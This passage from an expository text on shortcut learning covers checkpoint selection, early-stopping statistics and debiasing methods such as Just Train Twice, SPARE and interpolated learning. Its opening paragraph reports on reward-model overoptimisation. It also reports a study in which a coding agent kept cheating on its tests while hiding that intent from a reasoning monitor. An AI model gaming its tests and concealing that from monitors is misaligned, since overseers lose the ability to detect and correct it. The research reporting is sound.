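Reinforcement learning can fail in a similar way when the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained language models to score well on smaller reward models that imitated it. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, which measures how far its behaviour has moved. The large reward model's score followed *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*), where *α* and *β* are fitted constants, so it peaked at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1) and then fell, even as the smaller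 model's score continued to rise. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a coding agent whenever another language model judged from the agent's written reasoning that it was cheating on its tests. With too much optimisation, the agent still cheated often but no longer revealed its intentions in its reasoning. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, by contrast, out-of-domain performance generally improved over as many as 16 epochs of reinforcement learning, perhaps because the reward depended on success at the task rather than on a model's assessment of the answer.

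## Choosing how long to train and which checkpoint to keep

Training loss can fall without any gain in generalisation, so developers usually save a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) after each epoch and keep the one with the best in-distribution validation accuracy. The checkpoint chosen this way can rely heavily on the shortcut.

### A run in which validation accuracy picks the wrong epoch

Suppose a classifier has 1,000 validation examples. The shortcut gives the right answer on 950 of them, and the other 50 are counterexamples. Ten epochs of training give these invented results:

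| Epoch | Ordinary examples right (of 950) | Counterexamples right (of 50) | Overall accuracy | Counterexample accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 912 | 5 | 91.7% | 10% |
| 2 | 926 | 8 | 93.4% | 16% |
| 3 | 931 | 10 | 94.1% | 20% |
| 4 | 928 | 12 | 94.0% | 24% |
| 5 | 924 | 15 | 93.9% | 30% |
| 6 | 919 | 19 | 93.8% | 38% |
| 7 | 916 | 22 | 93.8% | 44% |
| 8 | 913 | 25 | 93.8% | 50% |
| 9 | 912 | 25 | 93.7% | 50% |
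| 10 | 911 | 26 | 93.7% | 52% |

A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the highest overall accuracy would choose epoch 3. Compared with that checkpoint, the epoch 8 classifier gets 15 more counterexamples right and 18 more ordinary examples wrong, so its overall accuracy is 0.3 points lower but its accuracy on counterexamples is 30 points higher. If half of the examples in later use were counterexamples, the epoch 3 classifier would score 59% and the epoch 8 classifier 73%. A developer who stops after two epochs without improvement in overall accuracy would end the run at epoch 5 and never reach epoch 8.

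The weights in the average cause the problem:

overall accuracy = 0.95 × ordinary accuracy + 0.05 × counterexample accuracy.

If counterexamples make up 5% of the examples, a 30-point gain on them adds only 1.5 points to the overall score, and a 1.6-point loss on ordinary examples cancels it. Tu and colleagues' BERT runs showed a similar pattern, with in-distribution accuracy levelling off several epochs before challenge-set accuracy did.

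Counterexample accuracy is a better guide, but an estimate from 50 examples is imprecise. The standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* independent examples is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 7.1 points for *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 50. The 95% interval for epoch 8 therefore runs from about 36% to 64%. Narrowing this to five points on either side would take about 385 counterexamples, or 7,700 validation examples if 5% of them are counterexamples.

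Comparing two checkpoints on the same examples is more precise, because only the examples whose result changes matter. Suppose that between epochs 3 and 8 the classifier corrects 17 mistakes on counterexamples and makes two new ones. The net gain of 15 has a standard error of about √19, or 4.4, so the improvement is clear. The difference of one counterexample between epochs 8 and 10 could easily be due to chance, and so could the overall difference of three examples between epochs 3 and 8. If 27 answers became right and 30 became wrong, that overall difference has a standard error of about 7.5.

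### What to track instead

If the validation examples have group labels, the natural choice is the checkpoint with the highest worst-group accuracy. This measure covers only the shortcuts the labels describe, and the smallest group may have very few examples. Accuracy can also fail to reflect progress, as it did in the two-weight model until time 23. Tracking the average loss on counterexamples as well would have shown the improvement much sooner.

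A developer without group labels can use a challenge set if someone knows the shortcut well enough to build one. Scores on a set made from templates may shift because of a narrow change in the network that makes little difference on natural text. Such a set can also be less informative than its size suggests. The scores of McCoy, Min and Linzen's 100 models on 5,000 HANS pairs varied as much as if each model had answered only about 14 independent questions.

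Once a developer has used a challenge set to choose a checkpoint, the score on that set is no longer a fair estimate of performance. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 50% and the developer tests each on 50 counterexamples. If their errors were independent, the best would score about 61% on average, by luck. Checkpoints from one run tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces this inflation, but trying many learning rates and random seeds increases it. The developer may also end up with settings that suit the test's templates. It is safer to choose the checkpoint on one set of counterexamples and report the score on another that differs in source or construction, for example held-out MNLI pairs for the choice and HANS for the reported score.

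Shortcuts are rarely labelled for language models trained on long chains of thought, so developers need other stopping signals. One possible signal is training token accuracy, which Kopiczko and colleagues found plateaued once a model had memorised its training answers. It is a poor measure of data quality, though, since the students in Li, Xi and colleagues' study fitted DeepSeek-R1's solutions more closely but learned less from them. Response length can help identify a model that has not yet learned to finish, especially when combined with the share of answers that reach the length limit, but a model can also give short answers because it has stopped reasoning. Neither signal would have detected the rise in harmful compliance that Ren and colleagues measured, so a developer needs a separate safety test at each checkpoint.

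### Using early mistakes in place of group labels

Labelling every training example by group is expensive. The early preference for shortcuts offers a substitute, because a network that follows the shortcut gets the counterexamples wrong. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, turned this into a simple procedure:

1. Train a first network in the ordinary way for *T* epochs.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
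3. Make a new training set that contains each of these examples *λ* times and every other example once.
4. Train a second network on the new set and discard the first.

The method depends on *T*. If the first network has trained too little, its mistakes include many ordinary examples that it hasn't learned yet. If it has trained too long, it may have memorised the counterexamples, leaving few or no mistakes to collect. The choice is easy in the two-weight model, where at any time from the first step until time 23 the mistakes are exactly the counterexamples, but real networks don't separate the two kinds of example so cleanly.

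Liu and colleagues choose the values of *T* and *λ* that give the second network the highest worst-group accuracy on a small validation set with group labels. The method therefore still needs group labels, but far fewer. The search can take a lot of compute. With five values of *T* and four of *λ*, a developer could take all five first networks from a single training run, but would have to train 20 second networks.

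Across two image and two text datasets, the procedure raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points on average and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. It closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO, which directly minimises the worst group's loss and requires a group label for every training example.

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, avoid a fixed stopping epoch by training two networks side by side. They observed that the loss on counterexamples first rises and begins to fall only when the loss on ordinary examples is close to zero, as in the two-weight model. The first network is meant to stay biased, and its loss is (1 − *p*^*q*)/*q*, where *p* is the probability of the correct label and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by *p*^*q*. With *q* = 0.7, this factor is 0.93 for an example with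 *p* = 0.9 but only 0.12 for one with *p* = 0.05, so the network learns mainly from examples it already fits well.

The second network uses cross-entropy and gives each example the weight

*W* = biased network's loss / (biased network's loss + second network's loss).

A counterexample with losses of 4 and 1 gets a weight of 0.8, while an ordinary example with losses of 0.01 and 0.1 gets a weight of about 0.09. On coloured digits where colour agreed with the label in 99.5% of training images, accuracy on test images whose colours were unrelated to the label rose from 35.3% to 63.4%. With 95% agreement, accuracy rose less, from 77.6% to 85.4%.

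Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, look at the network's outputs instead of its mistakes. They prove that, early in the training of a two-layer network, the contributions of the shortcut and the core feature grow roughly in proportion to

‖*v*ₛ‖²(*n*ₛ − *n*′ₛ) and ‖*v*꜀‖²*n*꜀.

Here ‖*v*‖ is the size of a feature, *n*꜀ is the number of examples in the class, *n*ₛ is the number of those with a given shortcut value, and *n*′ₛ is the number of examples in the other class with the same value. The proof uses squared error, but for the two-weight model the formula gives a ratio of 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, which matches the growth rates at the start of training. A difference this large separates ordinary examples from counterexamples almost immediately.

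Their method, SPARE, groups the examples in each class by the network's outputs after one or two epochs, then samples from the smaller groups more often. The table shows worst-group accuracy in their comparison. Training compute is relative to ordinary training and excludes the search for settings.

| Method | Training cost | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1× | 62.6% | 47.7% |
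| Learning from Failure | 2× | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 5–6× | 83.1% | 81.5% |
| SPARE | 1× | 91.6% | 90.3% |

SPARE also had the highest average accuracy of the three corrective methods on both datasets. Part of its saving comes from searching fewer epochs for a stopping point, since the other methods may need to consider anything from epoch 1 to epoch 60. But the figure of one or two epochs applies to the pretrained networks in this table. When Yang and colleagues trained a network from scratch on a larger set of photographs, they used the groups from epoch 8.

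The stopping epoch matters more when there is a second shortcut. In UrbanCars, a dataset of city and country cars, both the background and a nearby object indicate the class in most training images. The next table shows how many points below in-distribution accuracy each method scored when one or both clues were misleading.

| Method and stopping epoch | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
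|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice, epoch 1 | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, epoch 2 | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| SPARE, epoch 2 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 8.9 |

Training the first network for one more epoch changed which shortcut the final network relied on more. A developer who had labelled only the objects would have preferred epoch 2 and missed the larger error on backgrounds. The size of SPARE's advantage is uncertain, because these figures imply a worst-group accuracy of 87.7%, while the paper's main comparison gives 76.9%. Both are well above the 55.8% for Just Train Twice.

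All three methods assume that the network relies on the shortcut most strongly early in training. This may not always hold, because Shinoda and colleagues found a shortcut that emerged late, and LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy fell as training went on.

### How wrong labels mislead these methods

Nam and colleagues point out that networks also tend to learn randomly labelled examples late. In any method that relies on early mistakes, wrongly labelled examples can therefore look like counterexamples to the shortcut.

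Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples with two possible labels, including 500 counterexamples to the shortcut, and the first network follows the shortcut perfectly. If all the labels are correct, the network's mistakes are the 500 counterexamples, and repeating them 19 times balances the 9,500 ordinary examples. If 5% of the labels in each group are wrong, its mistakes are 475 correctly labelled counterexamples and 475 mislabelled ordinary examples. Repeating these 19 times gives a training set with 9,025 copies of mislabelled ordinary examples and 9,025 correctly labelled ordinary examples. Half of the labels on ordinary examples are now wrong, up from 5%, so the core feature no longer predicts the label on these examples.

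A smaller *λ* would do less damage, and tuning on a validation set with clean labels should lead to one. If the validation labels are wrong as often as the training labels, worst-group accuracy measured on them is less reliable.

Direct evidence is harder to interpret. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, trained BERT on MNLI with 5% of the labels made wrong. In-distribution accuracy was 41.8% with ordinary training and 36.9% with Just Train Twice. This difference fits the argument above, but ordinary training had reached 84.9% on clean labels, and 5% noise would not normally cut that in half. Group DRO, which doesn't use early mistakes, did slightly worse than Just Train Twice, at 35.9%. Because several methods failed together, the experiment doesn't show a particular weakness in methods that rely on early mistakes.

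### The learning rate and the first steps

Choosing among the checkpoints of one run helps only if at least one of them is good, which can depend on the learning rate. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks at many learning rates, in most cases until they fitted every training example. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy over each range of learning rates. The test images have no link between shortcut and label, except in the last row, which gives worst-group accuracy.

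| Task and shortcut | Network | Learning rates | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, with colour as shortcut | Fully connected | 0.001–0.5 | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Digit, with colour as shortcut | ResNet18 | 0.001–0.25 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Left digit, with brighter right digit as shortcut | ResNet50 | 0.001–0.1 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Photograph, with digit as shortcut | ResNet18 | 0.001–0.25 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
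| Hair colour, with gender as shortcut | Pretrained Swin Transformer | 10⁻⁷–10⁻⁴ | 40.9% | 48.2% |

Higher learning rates generally gave better accuracy, up to the point where training became unstable. The gain was only 7.3 points in the last row, the closest to ordinary fine-tuning, and 3.4 points for the fully connected network.

Longer training did not make up for a low learning rate. When Barsbey and colleagues continued training on the coloured digits until the loss fell below 10⁻⁵, test accuracy hardly changed after the network had fitted the training set, at either low or high learning rates. The two-weight model can't explain this, because when steps are small, a lower learning rate only slows its training, and taking more steps fully compensates.

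They propose that large steps make a network's outputs grow quickly, so it becomes very confident while still following the shortcut. Its mistakes on counterexamples then dominate the loss. For example, if 5% of a batch are counterexamples with a margin of −2 and the rest are ordinary examples with a margin of 2, the counterexamples contribute 47% of the loss and 28% of the gradient with respect to the outputs. Doubling every output raises these shares to 92% and 74%. A large step in response to these mistakes can disrupt the parts of the network that detect the shortcut, whereas small steps let the network keep those parts and memorise the counterexamples.

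Confidence can only help in this way if the batch contains counterexamples for the network to get wrong, so this explanation doesn't necessarily conflict with Pezeshki and colleagues, who improved networks by penalising confidence. Barsbey and colleagues support their explanation by showing that test accuracy closely tracked the largest share of the loss that counterexamples reached during training. The learning rate affects both quantities, so the correlation alone doesn't establish the mechanism.

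The learning rate's effect appears early in training. On CIFAR-10, networks trained at a rate of 0.1 for the first 1,000 steps (two epochs) and 0.001 afterwards ended up almost as accurate as those that kept the high rate throughout. The task was ordinary image classification with no labelled shortcut. If the result also holds for shortcuts, a developer can't undo a poor start by choosing a later checkpoint.

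Barsbey and colleagues warn that the learning rate also affects early-error methods, because it changes how strongly the first network relies on the shortcut. A value of *T* that works at one learning rate may not work at another.

Liu and Gurevych (2024), in *Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, changed the first steps of training by starting with only the top of the network trainable and unfreezing another block of layers every *k* steps. They mostly tested on inputs that differed in kind from the training data, such as noisy images or other languages, rather than on shortcuts. The best *k* improved accuracy on corrupted images by 30.6 points for handwritten digits and 3.3 points for CIFAR-10, but waiting too long to unfreeze layers reduced in-distribution accuracy.

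Those gains assume that someone already knows the best *k*. To choose it from the training data alone, Liu and Gurevych tracked how sensitive the network's predictions were to small changes in its weights, using the trace of the Fisher information:

tr(*F*) = average of ‖∇ log *p*(*ŷ* | *x*)‖²,

where the label *ŷ* is drawn from the network's own predictions. They set *k* to the point where this quantity stopped changing rapidly. The gains were then 20.8 points for digits and 1.2 for CIFAR-10, so the rule captured about two thirds of the possible improvement in one case and little more than a third in the other.

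Worst-group accuracy rose from 56.9% to 58.3% over four runs on Waterbirds, their only test with a known shortcut. They take this as confirmation that a gradual start reduces reliance on shortcuts, but a 1.4-point gain is too small to show much. Varying how long the learning rate stayed low at the start changed results on unfamiliar images by at most 1.7 points.

### Alternatives to more epochs

If a network has already learned the core feature but its last layer gives the shortcut too much weight, retraining that layer may be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues proposed this in 2022. After ordinary training, the developer freezes the rest of the network and fits a new last layer to data in which every group is equally common. Fitting one layer takes little compute, but someone has to label which group each example in those data belongs to.

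In Yang and colleagues' comparison, retraining on a balanced part of the training set reached 90.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 80.1% on CelebA, using about as much compute as ordinary training. On UrbanCars it reached only 44.5%, while balancing the groups when training the whole network reached 73.9%. Retraining can't recover a core feature that the frozen layers don't represent well, and a balanced set may also contain too few examples of the rarest combinations.

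New data can help too, as LaBonte and colleagues found on CivilComments. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen (2022) trains the features on one part of the training set and the classifier on another, so the classifier learns from examples that the features were not fitted to. The method's only extra setting is the share of the data in each part, and Nguyen reports that it consistently compares well with group DRO and Just Train Twice.

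Interpolated learning tries to change the features as well. Korakakis and colleagues first train a small network and treat the examples it misclassifies as counterexamples. They then train the main network, and for each ordinary example they pick a random counterexample with the same label and mix the two internal representations:

*z* = (1 − *λ*) × ordinary representation + *λ* × counterexample representation,

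with *λ* drawn evenly between 0 and 0.5. The label stays the same, and the counterexamples themselves remain unmixed. If the core feature is 1 in both representations and the shortcut is 1 in the first and −1 in the second, the mixture keeps a core feature of 1 but has a shortcut of 1 − 2*λ*, or 0.5 on average. The shortcut becomes a weaker clue while the core feature stays intact.

Mixing ordinary representations into the counterexamples and allowing *λ* to go up to 1 each lowered accuracy on HANS, which supports this account. HANS scores were about 75% whether the first network was a tiny BERT, a large BERT or an ordinary BERT stopped after three epochs, so this method seems less sensitive to the stopping epoch than Just Train Twice.

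The same study compared several methods using BERT-base, with five seeds each.

| Method | MNLI | HANS | PAWS | Hours of training on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.9% | 62.4% | 33.8% | 4 |
| Just Train Twice | 84.1% | 71.8% | 52.5% | 8 |
| Last-layer retraining | 84.4% | 72.3% | 53.5% | 4 |
| Interpolated learning | 84.6% | 75.6% | 56.9% | 5 |

Tu and colleagues' BERT-base models scored 62.5% on HANS and 36.1% on PAWS when trained for up to 20 epochs. All three alternatives did clearly better, with little loss of in-distribution accuracy. On PAWS, where more epochs barely helped, they scored about 19 to 23 points higher than ordinary training. The two studies used different software, so small differences between their results mean little. If interpolated learning is 98% accurate on the half of HANS where the shortcut works, its accuracy on the other half is only about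 53%.

Interpolated learning may not remove the shortcut from the network. Korakakis and colleagues measured how easily a simple classifier could detect word overlap in the internal representations, where a higher value means easier detection. The value was 2.9 after ordinary training, 3.0 after last-layer retraining and 2.7 after interpolated learning, and these differences are within the variation between runs. It was 3.9 after Just Train Twice, even though that network did better on HANS.

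When the shortcut is known, adding counterexamples to the training data can help more than any of these methods, as Tu and colleagues found by training directly on challenge-set examples. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen's template pairs are easy to write and make each epoch on MNLI only about 8% longer, but the network may learn only the constructions they contain. Varied sentences like those in PAWS are harder to produce. With either kind of example, the developer also needs a new challenge set, because the old one now resembles the training data.
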